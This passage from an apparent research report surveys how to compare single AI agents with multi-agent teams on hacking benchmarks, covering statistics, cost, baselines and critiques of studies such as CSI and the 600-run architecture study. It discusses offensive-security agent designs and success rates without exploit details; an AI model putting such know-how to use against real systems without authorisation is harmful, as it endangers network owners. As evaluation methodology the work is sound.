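$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + u_i + (b + v_i)\,T$$

*T* is 1 for the team and 0 for the single agent, and *p* is the chance of success on task *i*. The term $u_i$ represents how easy or hard the task is for both systems, *b* is the team's typical advantage, and $v_i$ lets that advantage differ between tasks. Testers who leave out $v_i$ assume that the team helps equally on every task, and many runs on a few tasks will then make the estimate of *b* look too certain.

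Such a model can handle unequal numbers of runs, and it improves the estimate for a task with few runs by using data from the other tasks. But its intervals depend on its assumptions. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested a related model on simulated pass-or-fail data, and the model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. For a single comparison of two systems, the bootstrap is probably the better default because it makes fewer assumptions and is easier to check.

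### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The *Second Look* executor succeeded in 45 of 90 runs, three on each of 30 tasks. Treating the runs as independent, as if they came from 90 different tasks, gives a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. The correct figure is 8.3. Assuming independence means counting a task that the executor solves every time as three pieces of evidence about its general ability, although the second and third runs add almost nothing.

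*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054 overall and by 0.300 on a single task. If the tasks had equal weight, that task added 0.060 to the overall difference, so the lead would have vanished without it. The author then ran each configuration three times, but averaged the repeats for each task and analysed five pairs of scores rather than fifteen.

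Different tasks can also be too similar to count as independent. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. CyberGym's 1,507 bugs come from only 188 projects, according to He and colleagues, and a team that handles one bug in a project well may also handle the others well. A tester should therefore resample whole projects rather than individual bugs in the bootstrap. For the 171 guided subtasks that *CT0* takes from Cybench, the tester should resample whole challenges.

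### One target attacked 400 times

He et al. cite a study that repeated the same attack 100 times per agent, with success rates "ranging from 25% to 85%", as evidence that single runs are unreliable. They say in one place that it covered five agents, but the original, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), covers four models. The 25% and 85% are the success rates of different models, so the range reflects differences between models, not one model's variation from run to run.

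The target was a server with three weak services: a web shop open to database attacks, a login with a guessable password, and a file server that let anyone in. The table shows how many services each model broke into in its 100 runs:

| Model | All three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
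| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 |

The rows do support He and colleagues' broader point, because a tester who ran Qwen2.5-Coder once could have reported anything from none of the three services to all three.

Claude's row mostly reflects a server outage. All 39 of its incomplete attacks came in runs cut short by overloaded Anthropic servers. An earlier draft had mistaken these interruptions for safety refusals. Claude's success rate against the web shop fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. If a tester had run a single agent first and a team second during that period, the outage would have looked like a disadvantage of using a team. Alternating single-agent and team runs, or running them in random order, prevents this.

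Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model and target, which gives an interval of about ±18 points for a success rate near 50%. With 100 runs, the interval is about ±10 points. But all 400 runs in the study attacked the same server, so it measures variation between runs well but not variation between tasks. Someone comparing architectures would learn more by spreading the same number of runs over many targets.

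### The best of many architectures

Suppose a developer tries ten equally good team architectures, each once on the same 40 tasks. If luck typically moves a score by 5 points, the best of the ten will on average score about 8 points above its true rate. It would then appear to beat a single agent that had only one try, even if teamwork added nothing.

Running more significance tests raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Erdem ran 37 tests and used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. Claude got into the file server in 61% of runs and Qwen2.5-Coder in 79%. Before correction, this gap had a *p*-value of 0.009, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur 0.9%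 of the time. The correction raised the value to 0.052, just above the 5% threshold, so Erdem no longer counted the difference as significant.

As with the choice of baseline, selecting the architecture on separate practice tasks avoids most of this.

### Spending runs where uncertainty is highest

Some tasks need few repeats. If both sides have solved a task in five runs out of five, a sixth will rarely change anything. The AI Security Institute's free tool optstop uses this to save runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* and Pilditch's paper describe how it works:

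1. The tester decides how precise the results must be, for example an interval no more than 5 points wide.
2. As results arrive, a statistical model updates the interval for each task and for the suite as a whole.
3. The tool stops repeating a task once its interval is narrow enough. It stops the whole evaluation when the overall interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking.
4. If neither happens, the evaluation uses all its planned runs.

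When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is. Otherwise it might stop running a task just before a rare success, which could be the most important result in a test of dangerous capabilities.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and between 59% and 84% with pass-or-fail scoring. Stopping early changed no score by more than 2.2 points. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, not hacking, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from designs with fewer tasks or runs. On a 40-task hacking suite, the overall interval would probably never get as narrow as 5 points, so optstop would stop only once the interval had levelled off.

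Optstop also measures each system's score separately, not the difference between the two. If it ends one system's evaluation early, that system may have skipped tasks that the other attempted, so the two can't be compared on those tasks. A tester should first run both systems on every task, then use Optstop to decide which tasks to repeat, and give both systems the same repeats.

Its rules do avoid one common mistake, because they don't depend on which side is ahead. A tester who checks the results every evening and stops as soon as the team has a significant lead will find a false lead far more than 5% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, proposes sequential testing, a family of methods that account for repeated checks.

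### What to report

A published comparison should include at least:

- the number of tasks, how the tester chose them, and how many separate projects or contests they come from
- the number of runs per task on each side, their order and dates, and the rule for stopping
- successes and attempts for every task and both sides, in a file that others can reanalyse
- the number of tasks that only the team solved and the number that only the single agent solved
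- the difference between the two sides with a 95% interval, and the method used to calculate it
- every run the tester discarded or repeated, with the reason
- how many architectures, prompts and models the developer tried on each side, and on which tasks
- the model versions, the limits per run, and what each side actually spent

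## Controlled comparisons on single targets

Few hacking studies change only how the agents are organised. The largest that does, *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026), compared a single agent with four kinds of team on the same small programs, using 600 runs in total. The most successful team, three agents that never communicated, cost about three times as much per run as the single agent.

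### The 600-run study

The targets are ten web services written in Python and ten network services written in C, each 15 to 44 lines long. Every target has one vulnerability that an attacker can reach over the network, and each vulnerability is of a different type. The web services include a login page open to database attacks and an account page with an insecure direct object reference. The vulnerabilities in the C programs include a buffer overflow, a hard-coded password and a race condition.

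Pairing five architectures with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) gives 15 systems. Each system attacked each of the 20 targets once in whitebox mode, with the source code visible, and once in blackbox mode, for a total of 600 runs. The live service is identical in both modes.

The main measure is validated detection. A run succeeds if the system names the right type of weakness and a test confirms that the attack works. A program, not a language model, decides whether the run succeeded.

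David and Gervais describe the architectures as their software actually runs them:

- **Single agent.** It writes an ordered list of suspected weaknesses and tests them one after another with fixed exploit probes, until one works or the list runs out.
- **Independent copies.** Three agents like the single one do the whole job separately. The software returns the best of the three results, putting a confirmed weakness ahead of an unconfirmed one.
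- **Voting peers.** Three agents examine the target separately, and each votes for its top suspicion. The system tests the winner and, if that fails, the runner-up.
- **Central planner.** A planner writes an ordered list, but only the first item goes to an exploit specialist. If the attack works, a validator checks it again.
- **Hybrid.** Two branches each write a list. One tests the planner's first suspicion and the other tests one alternative. The system keeps the stronger result, and a validator may check it again.

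These teams are simple. The peers exchange only one vote each, and the validators can't send a team back to look for a different weakness. D-CIPHER's planner, by contrast, revises its plan after every executor's summary, so the results for the central planner are weak evidence of how a planner like D-CIPHER's would perform.

| Architecture | Suspicions it can test | Validated, all runs | Whitebox | Blackbox | Cost per finding | Cost per run |
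|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Its whole list | 50.8% | 68.3% | 33.3% | $0.058 | $0.029 |
| Independent copies | Three whole lists | 64.2% | 75.0% | 53.3% | $0.143 | $0.092 |
| Voting peers | Two | 45.8% | 66.7% | 25.0% | $0.212 | $0.097 |
| Central planner | One | 36.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | $0.115 | $0.042 |
| Hybrid | Two | 51.7% | 71.7% | 31.7% | $0.155 | $0.080 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the cost per finding multiplied by the success rate, for example $0.058 × 0.508 for the single agent. With 120 runs per architecture, these costs add up to $40.88, the total that David and Gervais report.

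In blackbox mode, without the source code, the copies had 12 more successes in 60 runs than the single agent, a gain of 20.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 33.3, from a bootstrap over the 20 targets). In whitebox mode, with the source code, they had four more successes in 60 runs, a gain of 6.7 points (interval 0.0 to 15.0).

The whitebox gain may be small partly because there was little room for a larger one. Each target had 15 whitebox runs across all architectures and models. All 15 succeeded on nine targets and none succeeded on four, so only the other seven targets could show a difference between architectures. The failures on the four targets seem to reflect a limit of the test rather than of the agents, because the systems named the right weakness in 49 of those 60 runs, including every run on two memory bugs, but never got a confirmation. If no run on those four targets could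 have been confirmed, the highest possible whitebox score was 80%, and the copies reached 75%.

### Three attempts under another name

Because the copies share nothing, *PACE* would classify them as a single-agent system. Running them is equivalent to making three attempts and keeping the best, on a task where a program can check which attempt worked. They could be expected to beat a single attempt, so the study mainly measures by how much.

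The size of the gain is also about what repetition alone would produce. On 11 blackbox targets, some runs succeeded and others failed. The single agent succeeded in 14 of its 33 runs on these. If it had the same chance on each of them, three tries would succeed 81% of the time, or in about 27 of 33 cases. The copies succeeded in 26. (The targets differ in difficulty, so the true expectation is somewhat below 27.)

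David and Gervais set the same limits for every architecture and describe the budgets as matched, but spending still differed. The median run took 85 seconds and the timeout was 1,800, so the limit rarely had any effect, and each architecture's spending depended on its design. The copies cost 3.1 times as much as the single agent, and the voting peers 3.3 times as much. The copies' 16 additional findings added $7.47 to the cost, or $0.47 each, about eight times the single agent's cost per finding. That may still be a good price for a company that needs to find every vulnerability.

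Retries were unequal as well. If its first suspicion is wrong, the single agent tries the second, but the central planner's run fails, even when the right answer is next on its list. This rule could account for the whole 14-point gap. It should be possible to check in the run logs how many of the single agent's 61 successes came from the first item on its list. The planner had 44 successes with one item, so a figure near 44 would mean that the planner chose about as well as the single agent and only lacked the second chance.

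The vote has a similar problem because it discarded suspicions that the system could have tested cheaply and reliably. The peers spent slightly more than the copies and had 22 fewer successes.

The single agent's run log is also worth checking, because the main prompt, adapted from MAPTA, offers the model a "sandbox agent" and a "validator agent" as tools. If the single agent called either tool, and that tool was a separate model with its own context, those runs were partly multi-agent.

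The comparison lacks an arm in which the single agent makes three attempts at every combination of target, model and mode, and succeeds if any attempt works. One attempt at each combination already exists, so adding this arm would take 240 more runs and cost about $7. It would show whether the copies gained anything beyond the benefit of repeated attempts. They might have, because they use the prompt written for the sandbox agent, which may differ from the single agent's.

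Running the single agent three times would also give the other teams a baseline of roughly equal cost. Suppose the three attempts scored 64.2%, like the copies. The voting peers' five-point deficit against one attempt would then combine a 13.3-point gain from greater resources with an 18.3-point loss from the way they coordinated. The hybrid would trail the three attempts by 12.5 points while costing slightly less. The central planner spent only 1.4 times as much as the single agent, so a fair baseline for it would be between one and two attempts. The planner also needs a separate test arm in which it is allowed to work down its list.

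Some of the study's conclusions hold even without those runs. The single agent was by far the cheapest per finding. Neither the vote nor the hybrid beat unconnected copies that cost about the same, so the study gives no evidence that these forms of cooperation helped. It doesn't show that teams outperform single agents, because its only clear winner isn't a team in the relevant sense. It also doesn't show that central planning is a bad idea.

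The most common argument for teams is that a single agent forgets information when its context window fills up. The small targets also don't test this, because a 44-line program never fills the window. David and Gervais ran a separate 60-run pilot on two programs of more than 10,000 lines, but they treat it as a stress test, and two targets are too few to rank five architectures. The models are also old now. GPT-5.2 accounted for 63% of the spending, so the cost ratios mostly describe that one model.

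### Five ways to organise one solver

*Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?* (Voet, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared five ways of organising a solver's work on 74 cryptography challenges. The challenges come from a set of 150 that *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected from professional contests. Voet kept only "static" challenges, which the solver can finish with the supplied files and no remote server.

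Every run used GPT-5.2 with a command shell, the mathematics program SageMath and a tool for submitting flags. The model had one run per challenge, limited to 30 minutes and 30 turns. In the first phase of each run, it could read the files but not attempt a solution.

| Architecture | What happens after the files are read | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model reasons once and runs one script. Any error ends the run | 22 (29.7%) |
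| ReAct | An ordinary agent loop of commands and results | 26 (35.1%) |
| ReWOO | The model plans all its tool calls in advance, then carries them out | 23 (31.1%) |
| ADaPT | The model splits the problem into parts if it can't solve it directly | 25 (33.8%) |
| LATS | The model proposes and grades three plans, then pursues the most promising | 23 (31.1%) |

The highest and lowest scores differ by four challenges, which can't be statistically significant however the solved challenges overlap. The most favourable case for ReAct is that it solved everything the chain-of-thought baseline did plus four more. Even then, under McNemar's test, all four differences would favour the same system 12.5% of the time if the two systems were equally good.

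The five methods are ways for one solver to plan and retry. None is clearly a team, though the thesis doesn't establish whether ADaPT's subtasks or ReWOO's workers have separate contexts. The thesis is still relevant because planning and retrying are much of what a planner or checker adds to a team. On these challenges, elaborate planning used more resources than the ordinary loop and brought no benefit. ADaPT used 93% more tokens than the baseline on average on solved challenges, and 132% more across all runs. LATS ran out of time on 18.9% of the challenges, compared with 6.8% for ReAct.

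Voet attributes about 64% of the baseline's failures to programming errors, such as calling a SageMath function that doesn't exist. A loop returns the error to the model so it can fix it, and Voet concludes that architectures help with debugging, not with finding new cryptographic ideas. This is plausible, but the loop solved only four more challenges than the baseline. Most of the baseline's failed scripts must have had other faults too, or the loop ran out of turns before it could fix them.

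The turn limit may have mattered a lot. *AICrypto* allowed 100 turns and three attempts, and OpenAI's older o3 model, at its high reasoning setting, solved 54.0% of the full set. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the challenges and the number of attempts differ. But a 30-turn limit is especially restrictive for systems that spend turns on planning, and a higher limit could change the ranking.

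The results by category rest on even less evidence. ADaPT solved 50% of the discrete logarithm problems, and ReWOO solved 25% of the hash and stream cipher problems, where every other architecture scored zero. Each percentage represents a single solved challenge, and Voet doesn't claim a pattern. Repeated runs would have been more informative than a sixth architecture.

### Larger gaps under looser controls

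Peng and colleagues ran 13 specialised hacking systems on one model, but the systems differ in much more than the number of agents. The three single-agent systems averaged 67 of 130 points, and the other ten averaged 51. Teams of agents got the two highest scores, so the averages are better evidence of how easily a team can go wrong than of how well one can perform.

The results differed by difficulty. The tasks had 36 points available at the easy level, 54 at medium and 40 at hard. LuaN1ao, the team with the shared memory, scored only 26 on the easy tasks, while the best of the three single agents, XBow-Competition, scored 34. On medium and hard tasks combined, LuaN1ao led by 57 to 43. A well-connected team may therefore help more on harder tasks. However, each system kept its own default limit on rounds, there were only 22 tasks with two runs each, and the 14-point lead is equivalent to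 only about four flags.

*When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. In its system, CAESAR, one agent gathers evidence, a second forms hypotheses, a third picks a plan, executors carry it out and a validator decides which lessons to save. The researchers ran it five times on each of 25 challenges from a 2021 contest, with five challenges per category. With GPT-5, CAESAR succeeded in 44.8% of runs and a single agent in 9.6%.

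Qi and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but the limit they specify for the runs is one hour of elapsed time. The team's commands ran automatically. In the single-agent condition, a person typed in each command and copied the output back to the model, which used up part of the hour. On reverse-engineering challenges with GPT-5, the single agent took 54 to 65 minutes and the team took 23 to 30, so some of the single agent's failures may be timeouts. Qi and colleagues justify the manual work by saying that most current models can't operate a terminal by themselves, but GPT-5 did so as the lone executor in the *Second Look* study.

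The team's five runs weren't separate attempts either. Its success rate on reverse engineering rose from almost zero in the first run to about 80% in the fifth, which Qi and colleagues link to knowledge that the validator saved along the way. The first run is therefore the closest thing to a fair comparison:

| Category | Team, first run | Team, average of five | Single agent, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
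| Web | About 40% | 64% | 28% |
| Binary exploitation | About 20% | 48% | 8% |
| Reverse engineering | Almost 0% | 36% | 0% |

In the first run, the team led by about 12 points in two of these categories, which is less than one challenge when each category has five, and by almost nothing in the third. The saved knowledge may well be useful to someone who attacks the same target repeatedly. But a single agent could also keep notes between attempts, and the team would have to be compared with such an agent before the difference could be credited to teamwork.

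### Ten agents with a shared forum

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that communication helps. It compares teams of ten agents with ten agents working separately, and gives every agent 12 hours. Team members have their own contexts and workspaces, but can read and post notes on a shared forum at any time. They have no planner or assigned roles. A program scores every submission, and each group of ten, whether a team or separate agents, gets the score of its best one.

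Only one of the 12 tasks is about hacking. It comes from ExploitBench, involves attacking a browser, and has a scale from 0 to 16. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, a single agent averaged 3.75 and a team of ten averaged 5.40. But ten agents are ten chances, so the fair opponent is the best of ten separate agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that scores on this task are close to a normal distribution, for which the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation for a single agent was 0.75, so the gain splits as follows:

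$$5.40 - 3.75 = \underbrace{(5.40 - 4.90)}_{\text{sharing notes}} + \underbrace{(4.90 - 3.75)}_{\text{ten chances}}$$

About 70% of the gain comes from having ten chances and about 30%, or half a point, from the forum. The half point is based on ten teams whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.92. That gives a standard error of about 0.3, so on this task alone the half point could be luck.

The results on the other tasks, which range from mathematical proofs to fast code for graphics chips, make luck a less likely explanation overall. A team of ten agents did better than the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks, and ten such teams did better than 100 separate agents on ten of the 12. On the browser task, the ten teams' best score was 16.7% higher, which is consistent with scores of 7 and 6.

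One likely reason communication helped here but not in the 600-run study is that the agents had more to communicate. In David and Gervais' study, peer agents exchanged a single vote during runs that typically lasted a minute or two. The forum's members had 12 hours, could write whatever they liked, and worked on tasks that award points for partial progress, so one agent could continue another's unfinished attack. The questions in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* offered no comparable opportunity because all the evidence was available from the start.

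The two studies agree on the value of a manager. When Wang, Chen and colleagues had one agent assign the work, the teams did worse than those without a manager. Increasing team size also helped only up to a point. Ten teams of ten scored higher than a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried the larger team.

The comparison matches agent-hours, not tokens, so the teams may have used somewhat more or less compute than the separate agents. The model is also far from the strongest available. With the more capable DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams gained less on tasks that were already easy for the model, and Kim and colleagues found much the same with strong single agents. A frontier model might gain little from a forum on this browser task and more on a harder one.

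## Teams made of different agents

The ten agents that shared a forum were copies of one agent, and so were the three independent agents in the 600-run study. A developer can also combine different agents, for example by running both claude-code and Codex on the same challenge, or by giving each agent a different model. Running five different agents costs roughly as much as running one of them five times, so it is fair to compare the team with five attempts by its best agent.

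### When a different agent beats another attempt

Pass@k rises slowly when an agent keeps failing on the same tasks, and a different agent may fail on other ones. In this invented suite of ten tasks, agent A is better than agent B:

| Tasks | A, one run | B, one run | A twice | A and B once each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
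| 7–8 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 9–10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected number solved | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |

Agent A can solve at most six tasks, however many times it runs. Five runs each of A and B would together solve 7.9 tasks on average. But if the tasks B had a 50% chance of solving were 5 and 6 instead, adding one run of B to one run of A would bring the average total to 5.5, the same as running A a second time.

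The general rule follows from the definition of pass@2. Let *a* and *b* be the two agents' chances on a task, $P_A$ and $P_B$ each agent's pass@2, and *M* the success rate of one run of each. If the runs are independent,

$$M = \frac{P_A + P_B}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\left[(a-b)^2\right]$$

The mixed pair does at least as well as the average of the two repeated agents, and its bonus over that average grows as the agents' strengths diverge. The mixed pair beats two attempts by the better agent only if the bonus exceeds half the gap between $P_A$ and $P_B$. In the example, the bonus is 10 percentage points and half the gap is 5, so the mixed pair does better.

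Evidence is mixed on whether hacking agents differ enough to make up for one another's failures. Milner and colleagues describe CyBiasBench, a study of 630 sessions in which each of five agents kept to a few of ten attack families, whatever the prompt. Agents that favor different attacks could well fail on different targets. But Bouchari and colleagues found that claude-code and their own architectures struggled in the same categories of challenge.

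Outside security, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two diverse agents could match or outperform 16 identical ones, because identical agents mostly repeat one another. The agents were small models that voted or debated, so the ratio probably won't apply to a hacking team with a flag checker. *TUMIX* (2025) found little benefit beyond a certain number of agent types, partly because it is harder to choose between more candidate answers. That isn't a problem in a CTF challenge, where the checker identifies the correct flag.

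### Five scaffolds with one model

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, from May 2026, is the most direct test of different scaffolds on hacking tasks. Most of its researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. They ran five scaffolds once each on 33 Cybench challenges, with the company's alias2-mini model in all of them and the same time limits. They then combined four of the five in several ways:

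| Configuration | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Claude-code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Mistral Vibe, a minimal coding agent | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI, a short scaffold written by a language model | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI, the company's own framework | 7 | $727 |
| Solved by at least one of four (all but Mistral Vibe) | 17 | $8,841 |
| The four in parallel, without communication | 17 | $7,322 |
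| The four with a shared blackboard | 19 | $5,480 |

Mistral Vibe solved one challenge that the other four missed, which brings the total for all five to 18, at a cost of $9,811. The researchers conclude that combining different scaffolds works best.

The researchers did not run the best single scaffold, Codex, five times as a control. Five passes with Codex would have cost about $8,565, less than one pass with each of the five scaffolds. The researchers acknowledge that repeated runs might recover some of the challenges that only one scaffold solved.

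Codex's result with three attempts is hard to predict. In an earlier evaluation by the company, alias2-mini solved only 16 of the 33 challenges in three attempts, which suggests that repetition adds little, although the limits were different. But Bouchari and colleagues' executor gained 13 percentage points from three attempts. The same gain here would be about four challenges, enough to reach 19.

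The study's later runs suggest that some of the apparent differences between scaffolds were luck. Of the four scaffolds, Codex, claude-code and CAI had each solved one challenge that the other three had not. When all four ran again in parallel, none solved the one only Codex had solved. In the blackboard run, none solved CAI's, and CAI solved claude-code's in 3.3 minutes. It seems more likely that several scaffolds can solve these challenges occasionally than that each challenge needs a particular scaffold.

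The scaffolds also had unequal limits within a run. GCAI restarted whenever it used up its 300 turns, until time ran out, whereas CAI had to stop after 100 turns or $10 in spending.

Alias Robotics sells this system and advertises it with these results on its product page, *CSI Cybersecurity Superintelligence*. The company's launch post, *CSI multi-scaffold orchestration*, puts Codex's unique value at "exactly zero" shortly after naming a challenge that only Codex solved. The paper's discussion section contains a similar inconsistency left over from older data, so its main results tables are safer to rely on than its commentary.

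### What the blackboard added

In the blackboard team, the four scaffolds attack separate copies of the same challenge and share a file of notes. Software between the scaffolds and the model inserts reminders to read the file and add to it. Codex is the main writer and GCAI the main reader. Claude-code gets one instruction at the start, and CAI gets none because it had ignored them. The reminders stop halfway through the time limit, and the run ends for all four scaffolds when one finds the flag.

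The team cost $5,480, as much as 3.2 Codex passes. The researchers call this comparable to the cost of claude-code, but Codex solved as many challenges as claude-code for a third of the price. Three Codex passes would therefore be a reasonable baseline for the team's 19 solved challenges.

The parallel run without communication is a better control for the effect of sharing notes. The blackboard team solved two more challenges than the parallel team and cost $1,842 less, but CAI accounts for both extra solves. It was first to the flag on two challenges in the parallel run and four in the blackboard run, while the other three scaffolds had the same number of wins in both (seven for GCAI and four each for Codex and claude-code). CAI never read or wrote to the shared file, so its extra wins can't have come from the notes.

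A lead of two challenges is also too small to be statistically significant, no matter how much the sets of solved challenges overlap. The paper lists five challenges gained and one lost, which would give a total of 21, not the reported 19. The study therefore offers almost no evidence that communication helped.

Sharing solutions can even cancel the benefit of having different agents. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, gave teams 11 optimisation problems, none about security, and scored the solutions automatically. Some teams used one model, and others combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents' proposals became more alike within one round of reading each other's complete solutions. Compared with independent proposals, debate raised same-model teams' average score by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered mixed teams' average by 0.078.

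Criticism from a different model helped when the mistake was easy to find. On a problem with a weight limit, mixed teams that debated produced a valid solution in all ten runs, while same-model teams did so in two. On a problem where violations were hard to spot, mixed teams never produced a valid solution, while same-model teams did so in six of ten runs. This suggests that agents on a hacking team should share a confirmed password or the reason an attack failed, but not a complete attack plan. Ann and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it. Their evidence that mixing models helps comes mostly from one of the problems.

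### Mixing models

The comparison that the CSI study lacks does exist for models. Ziegler (2025), in *Agents Built From Alloys*, tested XBOW's agent on CTF-style tasks, with at most 80 steps per run and success if either of two runs found the flag:

| Two runs | Solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro twice | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 twice | 57.5% |
| One run with each | 57.2% |
| Two "alloy" runs | 68.8% |

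Pairing Sonnet with Gemini did no better than running Sonnet twice. The mixed pair scored about 5 points above the average of running Sonnet twice and running Gemini twice, so the models did have different strengths, but this only made up for Gemini being weaker.

In the alloy, the scaffold keeps one conversation and picks a model at random for each step. Each model treats the other's earlier messages as its own. If a task needs five ideas, and Sonnet easily finds three while Gemini easily finds the other two, each model may fail when run alone but succeed as part of an alloy.

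An alloy is a single agent because it has one running context, so the largest gain from mixing models in this test did not require a team. That alloy used the same number of model calls as the other pairs, but its cost may have differed because each model's provider has to cache the conversation separately.

The gain depends on the models. Alloys of two Anthropic models performed only at the average of the two, and pairing a model with a much weaker one could lower the score. In software repair, the SWE-bench team (2025) solved 333 of 500 tasks by alternating between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, more than with either model alone. Combinations with Gemini 2.5 Pro brought no particular improvement, although they had worked well for XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests. All these models are now old, so a tester would have to measure the effect again with current ones.

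### One agent playing every role

When all members of a team use the same model, one agent may be able to do the work of the whole team. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, tested this on programming, mathematics, question answering and travel planning, but not on security. Their method keeps a single conversation:

1. The scaffold adds the planner's instructions, and the model answers as the planner.
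2. It adds the executor's instructions to the same conversation, and the model answers as the executor with everything so far in view.
3. It continues in this way, following the original team's rules for who acts next.

The same model with the same instructions and history has the same probability of producing any given reply. If this holds at every step, the single agent and the team are equally likely to produce any given conversation. This proof assumes that tools always respond the same way to the same input and that turn-taking rules depend only on the visible record.

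It also assumes that every member of the team sees the full history, so it doesn't cover teams like D-CIPHER, whose executors start with an empty history. A single agent can still play those roles, but its context will contain more than theirs, which may help or hurt.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare a single agent with teams designed by two automatic methods. The single agent matched or slightly exceeded teams from their own method on all six main benchmarks. Against teams from the other method, AFlow, it scored lower on four of the six, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. On one set of questions, replacing an AFlow team with the single agent would cut the cost from $1.44 to $0.53 because more of the input is cached, though this estimate assumes perfect caching. Running time hardly changed when the researchers measured it with the open model Qwen-3 8B.

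A team of different models could do something that no single-model agent can, because one model can't reproduce another's replies. Different models also can't share cached input. The pilot experiment showed little sign of an advantage from mixing models. A team of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the best single-model result by at most 0.4 points on any benchmark, and trailed it by 2 to 5 points on three of the six. Xu and colleagues note that this team was not fully optimised.

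### Passing on the hard cases

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a single agent on each task, checked its answer and gave the task to a team only if the answer was wrong. This study also isn't about security, but the method suits CTF challenges because a program can check the flag.

If the single agent costs $C_1$ per task and solves a share *p*, and the team costs $C_2$, the expected cost per task is

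$$C_1 + (1-p)\,C_2$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the single agent solved 94% using about 526 tokens per problem, while the team used 8,837. Passing only the remaining 6% to the team would use an average of 526 + 0.06 × 8,837, or 1,056 tokens per problem, which is 88% less than using the team every time. On the much harder AIME problems, the single agent solved only 25%, so the team had to attempt the other 75% and the reduction was 20%. These figures assume that the team uses its average number of tokens on the problems passed to it. It probably uses more, since those problems are harder.

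The method also raised scores. On a set of data science problems, the single agent solved 62.9%, the team 62.3% and the combination 71.2%. This is not evidence for teams, because the combination included a second attempt at each problem that the single agent failed. A second attempt by the same agent might have done as well, but Gao and colleagues did not test that.

It is sometimes cheaper to try a team before a single agent. In Bouchari and colleagues' study, the single agent cost $0.90 per challenge and solved half of the challenges per run, while the team of three cost $0.59 and solved 58.9%. Running the single agent first, then the team on the challenges it failed, would cost about $1.20 per challenge. The reverse order would cost about $0.96.

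A system should decide whether to switch models once per task rather than at every step. *Brick* (2026), a paper on choosing between models, points out that an agent makes many model calls per task. A system that tries the cheap model first at each call pays for failed tries repeatedly.

The CSI results show that adding a second system can be cheap. Codex solved 15 of the 33 challenges for $1,713. Running CAI on the other 18 would have solved one more for at most $727. A second Codex attempt at those 18 would have cost at most $1,713 and would have had to solve at least two to add more than CAI.

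## Comparisons on machines and whole networks

A CTF challenge gives the attacker one target that is guaranteed to have a weakness. A company network may have thousands of machines, most of which don't help the attacker get further, and an attack on it can take days. Using a team of agents should help more on a network, but fair comparisons are also harder to run there. In the best-known comparison, the team ran for 16 hours, ten of which counted toward the results, while the single agents stopped within two hours.

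### Breadth, memory and time

The largest network tested in these studies has about 8,000 hosts (machines with a network address). Even at a minute per host, one agent would need about 133 hours to check them all. Ordinary scanning programs make this first pass much faster, but an agent still has to read their output and follow up on anything interesting.

A larger target also produces a longer record. Deng and colleagues report that their own agent used 12 model calls, 3.2 minutes and $0.18 on a typical website, and 234 calls, just over three hours and $28.50 on a network of five machines. Each call on the network cost roughly eight times as much, probably because the model had far more to reread. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. Forgetting earlier discoveries, such as a password found during the first scan,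 accounted for 18% of the 200 failed runs the researchers examined.

Elapsed time also matters more when a task takes hours instead of three minutes. An intruder, for example, has to finish before somebody notices.

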